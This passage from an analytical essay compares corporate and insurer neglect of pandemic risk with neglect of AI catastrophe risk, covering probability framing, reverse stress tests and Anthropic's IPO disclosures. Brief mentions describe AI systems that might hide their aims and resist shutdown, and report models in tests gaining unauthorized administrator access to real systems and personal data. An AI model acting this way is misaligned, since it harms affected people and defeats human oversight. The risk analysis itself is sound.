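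The disputes continued even after that. In October 2025 the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) noted that claims were still succeeding but that a six-year limit would soon bar new ones. In January 2026 the FCA (2026) was still discussing a case on whether insurers could subtract the government's wage support from what they owed. American insurers, many of whose policies contained the 2006 exclusion, won many of their cases.

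Insurers elsewhere moved quickly to exclude disease losses. The Lloyd's Market Association published a model clause for reinsurers in *Communicable Disease Exclusion (Property Treaty Reinsurance)* on March 30, 2020. The *Communicable Disease Endorsement*, a clause for property policies, excludes even losses arising from the "fear or threat (whether actual or perceived)" of a disease. A broker told Insurance Post that such wording was "almost omnipresent" after contracts renewed in January 2021 (*Exclusionary language around Covid-19 likely to be 'omnipresent' following 1/1 reinsurance renewals*). AI exclusions have spread similarly, but before any comparable disaster.

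Congress did not create a public scheme to replace the lost cover. Representative Maxine Waters proposed that the federal government pay up to $750 billion a year in pandemic claims above a cap on insurers' losses, modeled on the 2002 terrorism program. Doyle argued for a public-private partnership in 2020, and his company made the case to the Senate the following summer (South, 2021). By then Congress had spent trillions of dollars on direct relief, which made insurance for the next pandemic seem less urgent and gave businesses reason to expect another rescue.

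### Concern and spending since

Preparation for the next pandemic has fallen short even though COVID-19 killed millions of people. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that the world needed about $10.5 billion more in international money each year to prepare for pandemics. The fund they helped set up began with about $2 billion in total. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hard question of how countries would share virus samples and vaccines. Moderna and Pfizer had used mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, but in August 2025 the American health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

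Concern about pandemics has also faded, according to the United Nations survey of global risks. Disaster myopia would predict this, but it happened faster than in banking, where lenders took a generation to forget the defaults of the 1930s.

The declining interest is partly understandable for two reasons, but neither explains why spending has stayed so far below what the WHO and the World Bank recommended. Vaccine makers learned to produce a new vaccine in under a year, so a similar virus would probably do less damage now. Governments that prepare for a pandemic that turns out to be mild also get blamed for waste, as several in Europe were after they bought far more swine flu vaccine than people wanted in 2009.

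### How AI catastrophe compares

The table sets out how the two dangers differ.

| Feature | Pandemics, as seen before 2020 | AI catastrophe, as seen now |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Four influenza pandemics since 1918, none of which had crashed the stock market | None |
| Data | Over a century of deaths, but almost nothing on the cost of lockdowns | Tests of existing models and small failures, both poor guides to future systems |
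| Expert agreement | Wide agreement that another would come, but not on when or how bad | Deep disagreement, from 0.12% to 20% by 2100 in one set of discussions |
| Speed | Weeks to months | Anything from days to decades |
| Opponent | A virus, which evolves but cannot plan | Possibly a system that hides its aims and resists being switched off |
| Gains from running the risk | Small for most businesses | Potentially enormous |
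| Who can reduce it | Mainly governments | A few AI companies and the governments that regulate them |
| Who bears the loss | Governments, businesses, workers and the sick | Victims and taxpayers if it is survivable, and everyone if it is not |

Most of these differences make AI catastrophe easier to discount than a pandemic. Insurers cannot use past deaths to set a price, and investors have no agreed estimate of the risk. Waiting for clear signs is also more dangerous with AI, because a catastrophe could develop faster and involve an opponent. Most investors did not use the seven weeks between China's first report of COVID-19 and the market's peak, and an AI system that concealed its behavior might give them no warning.

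AI is easier to prepare for than a pandemic in a few ways. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, so a regulator or a large shareholder knows whom to approach, which they cannot know for the next virus. Investors also follow AI far more closely than they followed infectious disease in 2019, although they focus mostly on profits.

The pandemic is most useful as a test of the explanations for discounting. A probability cutoff cannot explain why companies neglected the danger, unless their managers had the odds badly wrong, because 4% a year is far above any cutoff in the insurance or banking rules. Companies also neglected it even though nobody thought influenza was science fiction, and even though a contract could cover the losses and Marsh was offering one. These explanations may still apply to AI, but removing the obstacles they describe, for instance by producing a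 well-supported annual probability, would not be enough to make companies prepare.

Short tenures, the yearly cost of protection and the hope of a government rescue were among the other pressures in both cases. Some businesses also believed they already had cover, as most companies in the Geneva Association's survey believed they had for generative AI.

COVID-19 is only one case, and people remember it because it was a catastrophe. A fair test of whether good precedents and expert warnings lead companies to prepare would include every danger that had both, even those that companies prepared for so well that nothing happened. Earlier pandemics were also weaker precedents than they seem, because they were a better guide to deaths than to lockdowns. They were still far better than any precedent for AI, yet evidence and precedent were not enough to make companies prepare.

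The exceptions had either a regulation or an earlier outbreak to prompt them. Life insurers held capital because a regulator used records of past deaths to set the amount they needed. Wimbledon bought its policy after a frightening outbreak. The four companies that wrote most about pandemics in their 2018 reports did most of their business in Asia, where SARS had struck. No company has yet been through an AI catastrophe, and no rule requires an insurer to hold capital against one.

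## Presenting AI risk to decision-makers

Some reasons for discounting AI catastrophe depend on how people hear about the danger, and a better presentation might change their minds. Other reasons depend on what people stand to lose. Explaining the danger better does not change the incentives of a fund manager who would bear none of the losses from a disaster.

In *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, Kunreuther and Meyer (2020) recommend predicting how an audience will misjudge a hazard before trying to explain it. Their "behavioral risk audit", illustrated with homeowners at risk of flooding, involves checking for six common biases and seeking a remedy for each. They advise planners to accept the biases and work around them. For example, homeowners who focus on the short term could pay for flood-proofing with a long-term loan whose yearly cost is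 less than the saving on their insurance, a financial incentive that a leaflet could not provide.

The table applies their approach to AI catastrophe.

| Why someone discounts the danger | What a presenter can do | Who will probably not change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is below their cutoff | Give the total chance over a longer period | People who think the total is tiny too |
| The loss is beyond their planning horizon | Show how much of the danger falls within it | A manager who expects to leave before then |
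| The scenario sounds like science fiction | Set out each step, with its cause and its cost | People with a good objection to one of the steps |
| No investment pays out after extinction | Add a disaster that most people would survive | Investors who could not hedge that disaster either |
| Other people would bear the loss | Very little | Anyone whose own incentives stay the same |

In the last case, only changing the person's stake is likely to work, for example through a capital requirement, legal liability or a different pay plan. Life insurers prepared for pandemics because a regulator made them hold capital.

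### Stating the odds over a longer period

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), thought the risk on a single trip was too small to worry people. By their estimate, 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip also rewarded drivers who had not buckled up. But over 40,000 trips in 50 years of driving, the chance of death was about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury about 33%.

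In a study of seat belt use, 79 people, mostly students, saw either the odds for a single car trip or the odds for a lifetime of driving. Of those who saw the single-trip odds, 10% thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of those who saw the lifetime odds expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second. When everyone later saw both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing.

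However, the single-trip group also read that wearing seat belts was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". Some people may have followed this advice rather than responded to the numbers. Slovic and his colleagues measured only what people said, and admitted that the effect might not last through years of safe driving.

Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther later tested longer periods in insurance experiments with high stakes and real payments. Their 2020 working paper is summarized in a Chicago Booth digest, *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?* One experiment suggested that presenting a 1% annual chance of a flood as 10% over ten years could help. Presenting a 0.1% annual chance as 1% over ten years might not be enough, so the digest suggests that insurers could quote an 18% chance over 200 years. Few executives would find a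 200-year period relevant to their decisions.

Rearranging the earlier formula for annual odds gives the total over *T* years, provided the annual chance *a* stays the same:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*T*

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 26%. Adding up the annual chances would give 30%, which is too high because it counts 30-year periods with several disasters more than once.

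Kunreuther and Meyer suggest telling homeowners that a 1-in-100 annual chance of a severe hurricane means a greater than 1-in-4 chance over 25 years. The correct figure is 22%, and the chance does not pass 1 in 4 until the 29th year. An audience of actuaries could stop trusting a presenter who makes a mistake like this.

A 1% annual chance of catastrophe and a 26% chance over 30 years describe the same danger, so it is honest to present either. The 30-year figure suits a life insurer or a pension fund, whose obligations last for decades. It is less relevant to a chief executive who expects to leave in four years, because the chance over that period is about 4%.

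### When the danger changes

This method suits floods because their probability changes slowly. Chaudhry and colleagues concede that people who think the odds change over time may give such figures less weight, and for AI they would be right.

Suppose the annual risk of extinction doubles every year and adds up to Hubinger's 10% over a decade. The risk is then about 0.01% in the first year and 5% in the tenth. Someone who assumed the first year's figure would hold for 30 years would report a total of 0.3%, while someone who did the same with the tenth year's figure would report 79%. Both calculations misrepresent the forecast because they treat a rising risk as constant.

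Presenters also have little room to make AI risk look larger by quoting it over a longer period, because most AI forecasts already cover long periods. The superforecasters' 0.38% is a total up to 2100, and they gave no estimate for the next century.

A better way to present a changing danger is to give the total chance of catastrophe by several dates, such as 2028, 2030 and 2036, along with the assumption that connects them. Executives can then find the date that matters to them. The presenter can also say what evidence would raise or lower the later figures, for instance whether an outside evaluator finds that a new model has crossed a warning threshold.

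### Turning a scenario into a risk report

The Citrini memo got Wall Street's attention with named companies, a date and a chain of causes that analysts could check. A presenter can describe a survivable AI disaster in the same way, giving the cause and cost of each step. Banks and insurers already use a format for this, the reverse stress test.

Suppose an insurer has €3 billion of capital and would have to close if that fell to €1 billion. In the test, its staff look for a single cause that could cost it €2 billion within a year. They suggest a hidden flaw in an AI agent that thousands of its business customers use.

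| Step | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers discover the flaw and get into customers' systems | None yet | €0 |
| The attackers shut the systems down for two weeks, and 2,000 customers claim an average of €400,000 on their cyber policies | €800 million | €800 million |
| Clients sue over missed work, and 1,500 customers claim an average of €400,000 on liability policies that do not mention AI | €600 million | €1.4 billion |
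| Markets fall, and the insurer's €2 billion of shares lose 30% | €600 million | €2 billion |
| Reinsurers pay part of the cyber claims | €300 million recovered | €1.7 billion |

The insurer survives only if its reinsurers pay, and they might refuse because the contract does not make clear whether thousands of break-ins count as one event.

Nobody has had to estimate a probability so far. The staff can count the policies, read their wording and look up the shareholdings. A director who doubts the story has to say which step is wrong, and may be right. For example, if only 500 customers use the agent, the insurer is in much less danger.

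The test also helps identify precautions. If the insurer limited cyber claims from a shared supplier to €100,000 per customer, the €800 million would fall to €200 million. The total would then be €1.4 billion even if the reinsurers paid nothing. The insurer could also clarify its liability policies and its reinsurance contract.

Probabilities matter when the directors compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit. Suppose the lower policy limit would reduce the insurer's premium income by €6 million a year and save it €600 million in the disaster. Judged only by expected loss, and ignoring reinsurance, the limit is worth having if the annual chance of the disaster is above 1%. Directors may find it easier to decide whether the chance is above or below 1% than to choose an exact figure.

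Expert surveys can help with that decision, but they rarely fit the scenario exactly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Their examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, which is above the insurer's 1%. But if only one in ten such catastrophes would hit the insurer in this way, the annual chance falls to about 0.2%, and the limit would cost five times its expected benefit. The directors might still want it as protection against ruin.

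The panel's estimates also look high. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be more than 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but a skeptical director could fairly ask how much lower.

The report to the insurer's board should list human extinction from AI separately from the cyberattack, with its own probability and a loss measured in lives. If the report leaves extinction out, the directors may lower the cyber limit and think they have dealt with AI catastrophe. If it treats extinction and the cyberattack as one danger, a director who finds extinction absurd may also reject the lower cyber limit, which is a cheap precaution. The insurer cannot hold capital against extinction, but if its €2 billion of shares include AI companies, it can vote for independent safety evaluations.

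### Making uncertain numbers usable

A director might accept the structure of a scenario and still object that any probability for it is a guess. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, discusses this objection in a 2026 post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She thinks it is wrong, but instead of arguing against it, she asks how to produce numbers that institutions would accept.

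Grace's main example is bankruptcy. A company cannot go bankrupt often enough for anyone to measure the frequency, yet investors do not dismiss the possibility as speculation. They study the company and make guesses, which together determine its share price. Other people then treat the price as a fact and change their decisions when it falls. She asks how else society turns subjective judgments into numbers that people act on, and leaves the question open.

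A bond's price can be converted into an implied chance of bankruptcy. Suppose a company's bond promises €100 in a year, the interest rate is zero, and lenders would recover nothing in a bankruptcy. If the bond sells for €95, lenders are behaving as if the chance of bankruptcy were about 5%. The true chance is probably lower, because lenders also want payment for bearing the risk. A finance director would still use the price without asking how often similar companies have gone bankrupt.

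A reader of Grace's post objected that traders have money at stake when they estimate the chance of bankruptcy, while most AI researchers who estimate the chance of doom do not. This objection is strong because traders who are consistently wrong lose money and influence, but a researcher can give the same wrong estimate for years. Betting on extinction would not solve the problem, because nobody would be left to collect.

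Prices are more useful for survivable disasters. An insurer could sell a bond whose buyers lose their money if an AI failure causes more than a certain amount of damage, and the interest buyers demanded would give a rough upper limit on their estimate of the odds. The World Bank's pandemic bonds produced such a price without any agreement on the true probability. They also showed how hard it is to write the conditions for payment, and an AI disaster would be even harder to define than a pandemic.

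Courts offer another answer to Grace's question. A jury cannot measure how often a defendant commits murder, yet society acts on its verdict because witnesses testify under oath and lawyers cross-examine them. AI risk estimates could gain some of the same authority if evaluators had full access to a developer's evidence, published their reasoning and answered critics in public. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an early version of this process, although METR relied on Anthropic's own account of the evidence in the first review.

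### Who gives the warning

The best-known warnings come from people who work for AI companies, and many listeners take them as a sales pitch. Coxon insisted that the September warning was "not a marketing stunt". *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) answers that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. Companies that have raised hundreds of billions of dollars need customers to believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful, and warning that it could end civilization makes it sound that way.

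Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects that AI companies have a strategic motive for warning about existential risk. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk about future threats, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control the technology. He notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused, and that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down its risks. But AI executives could be acting differently from nuclear executives because they are more worried, so the contrast does not prove his case.

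The listener has to judge how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if there were no danger. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, and that an AI company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, for publicity. The company's warning should raise the investor's estimate only to about 1.5%. If an independent evaluator would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real but only 10% of the time when it was not, its warning should raise the estimate from 1% to about 8%.

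Reassurance about AI risk deserves the same scrutiny as warnings. A chip maker's chief executive would probably call doomsday talk nonsense whether or not it was, so investors learn little from hearing that from one. Warnings are better evidence when they go against the speaker's interests. Coxon gave up a job at a company about to sell shares, which is hard to explain as marketing.

In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. An insurer's directors might listen more readily to their own chief risk officer than to an AI developer, because the risk officer knows the policies and will have to answer for the figures.

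### Tests of AI-risk messages

That survey comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues also report a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw the messages four at a time and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

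Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They did not test these explanations. Their method also compares messages with one another, so some theme had to come last, and an extinction warning could finish last and still have an effect. They were also looking for messages that would get voters to sign petitions, which may not persuade a bank to change its lending.

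Many critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

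The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People rated these harms as more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read. In one experiment, ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. The next experiment, with a larger sample, found no such drop.

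Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a presenter can mention extinction without making an audience forget about fraud or faulty software. They do not settle the critics' complaint about politicians. The survey measured the public's opinions immediately after people had read a few headlines, so it cannot show how a legislature uses its limited time, or test Kayser-Bril's claim that European leaders took up the language of extinction in 2023 and then weakened the rules on present harms.

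Longer exposure may have a larger effect on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports Kestin and Soares's survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The median estimate afterward was 70%, far above that of AI researchers in general. The survey had no control group, and people who attend such an event are probably unusually interested in the danger. Investors and insurers who already know the arguments may respond more like the experts.

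Another option is to present the risk through personalized what-if scenarios. According to *The As-If Machine* (2026), such scenarios, when produced with AI, make distant policy risks feel close. People who feel closer to a risk may still not spend money to reduce it.

No published experiment appears to have tested AI-risk messages on executives or investors, so any advice about persuading them relies on studies of students, voters and homeowners. A useful test would describe the same AI disaster to risk officers in different ways, such as an annual probability, a ten-year probability and a chain of losses. It would then record whether their firms bought reinsurance or changed a policy limit, because people can give an opinion in a questionnaire without committing to anything.

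### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to investors. The day after the September warnings spread, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would phrase the possibility that the company might end civilization. In its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern.

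Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The risks ranged from the loss of key staff to AI systems that act harmfully "independently and at scale". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as Meta published before its share sale.

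The more specific disclosures are the most useful to a professional reader. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. An insurer could use this incident to support the first step of a reverse stress test, but could not calculate anything from a sentence about risks to humanity.

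Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity*, quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. An insurer that expects to recover its losses by suing the developer should therefore assume that the developer's own insurance will run out.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. But Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share sales. Both can be right, since a few alarming sentences are easy to overlook among 93 pages of warnings about contracts and competitors.

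Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders can sue if a prospectus omits an important risk. A warning written partly to avoid lawsuits is weak evidence of what the company believes. Likewise, the references to pandemics in companies' annual reports before 2020 gave investors almost no information about which companies would suffer.

It is hard to tell whether investors reacted to the warnings, because Anthropic's shares had no public market price when the prospectus appeared. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4%, but he attributes this to slower revenue growth in the third quarter. Fortune covered an updated filing a week later under a headline about slower growth and higher costs.

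Analysts had examined similar matters before the filing. In a 2026 scorecard, PitchBook said that investors would demand extra return unless Anthropic had a credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a PitchBook analyst discussed AI models going rogue, alongside local opposition to data centers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) said the range of risks pointed to a unique challenge for public investors judging the technology's promise and peril.

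Disclosure may still be useful despite the calm response. Coxon and Hubinger had already made the danger front-page news, so investors learned little from the general warning. Extinction risk alone would also have given investors who believed the warning little reason to change their portfolios.

### When fear hides the odds

Alarming an audience may create the opposite problem. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people feeling strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. They may then demand expensive protection against an unlikely danger.

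His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty was $1, and to avoid a 99% chance it was $18, so the odds affected their answers. For the shock, the payments were $7 and $10, a difference of only $3 for a danger 99 times as likely.

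People struggle to distinguish small probabilities when they feel no strong emotion. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered about the same insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. A presenter who tells directors only that the chance of extinction is "small" may get the same reaction whether the figure is 3% or 0.0003%. Some researchers have reduced this problem by placing an unfamiliar risk on a scale beside familiar ones. For an insurer, the natural comparison is the 1-in-200 annual loss that its capital must cover.

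Sunstein says that a government trying to draw attention to a genuine danger should describe the worst case and avoid statistics. Slovic and his colleagues, by contrast, thought that lurid descriptions of car crashes would fail unless they also made a crash seem more likely. They cited earlier research on dental hygiene. People may find it easier to believe that neglecting their teeth will cause cavities than that it will cause blindness, so a more frightening threat can be less persuasive.

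The two views may apply to different audiences. A vivid account of extinction will probably do little to persuade directors who think it impossible, and may make them more convinced that they are hearing a film plot. Directors who already think it possible could become so frightened that they stop asking about the odds.

Sunstein's advice also assumes that the government knows the danger is real. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by a factor of 100 or more, and a presenter who hides the odds to increase concern is making the audience's decision for them. Fear might also lead insurers to withdraw useful cover from hospitals and small firms, or investors to sell all at once, even though selling would do nothing to reduce the danger.

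Sunstein accepts that concentrating on the worst case may be sensible under Knightian uncertainty, when nobody knows the odds. But extinction is a possible worst case for nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so a government cannot use this rule to decide how to divide its budget among them. Even rough probabilities would help with that decision.

An honest presentation would give the range of estimates alongside the potential loss, including both the superforecasters' 0.38% and Hubinger's 10%, with the dates each estimate covers. It would also identify who made each estimate and explain what they might gain from it. Admitting the disagreement won't necessarily make an audience complacent. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found that people were more willing to pay for insurance when the odds were ambiguous.
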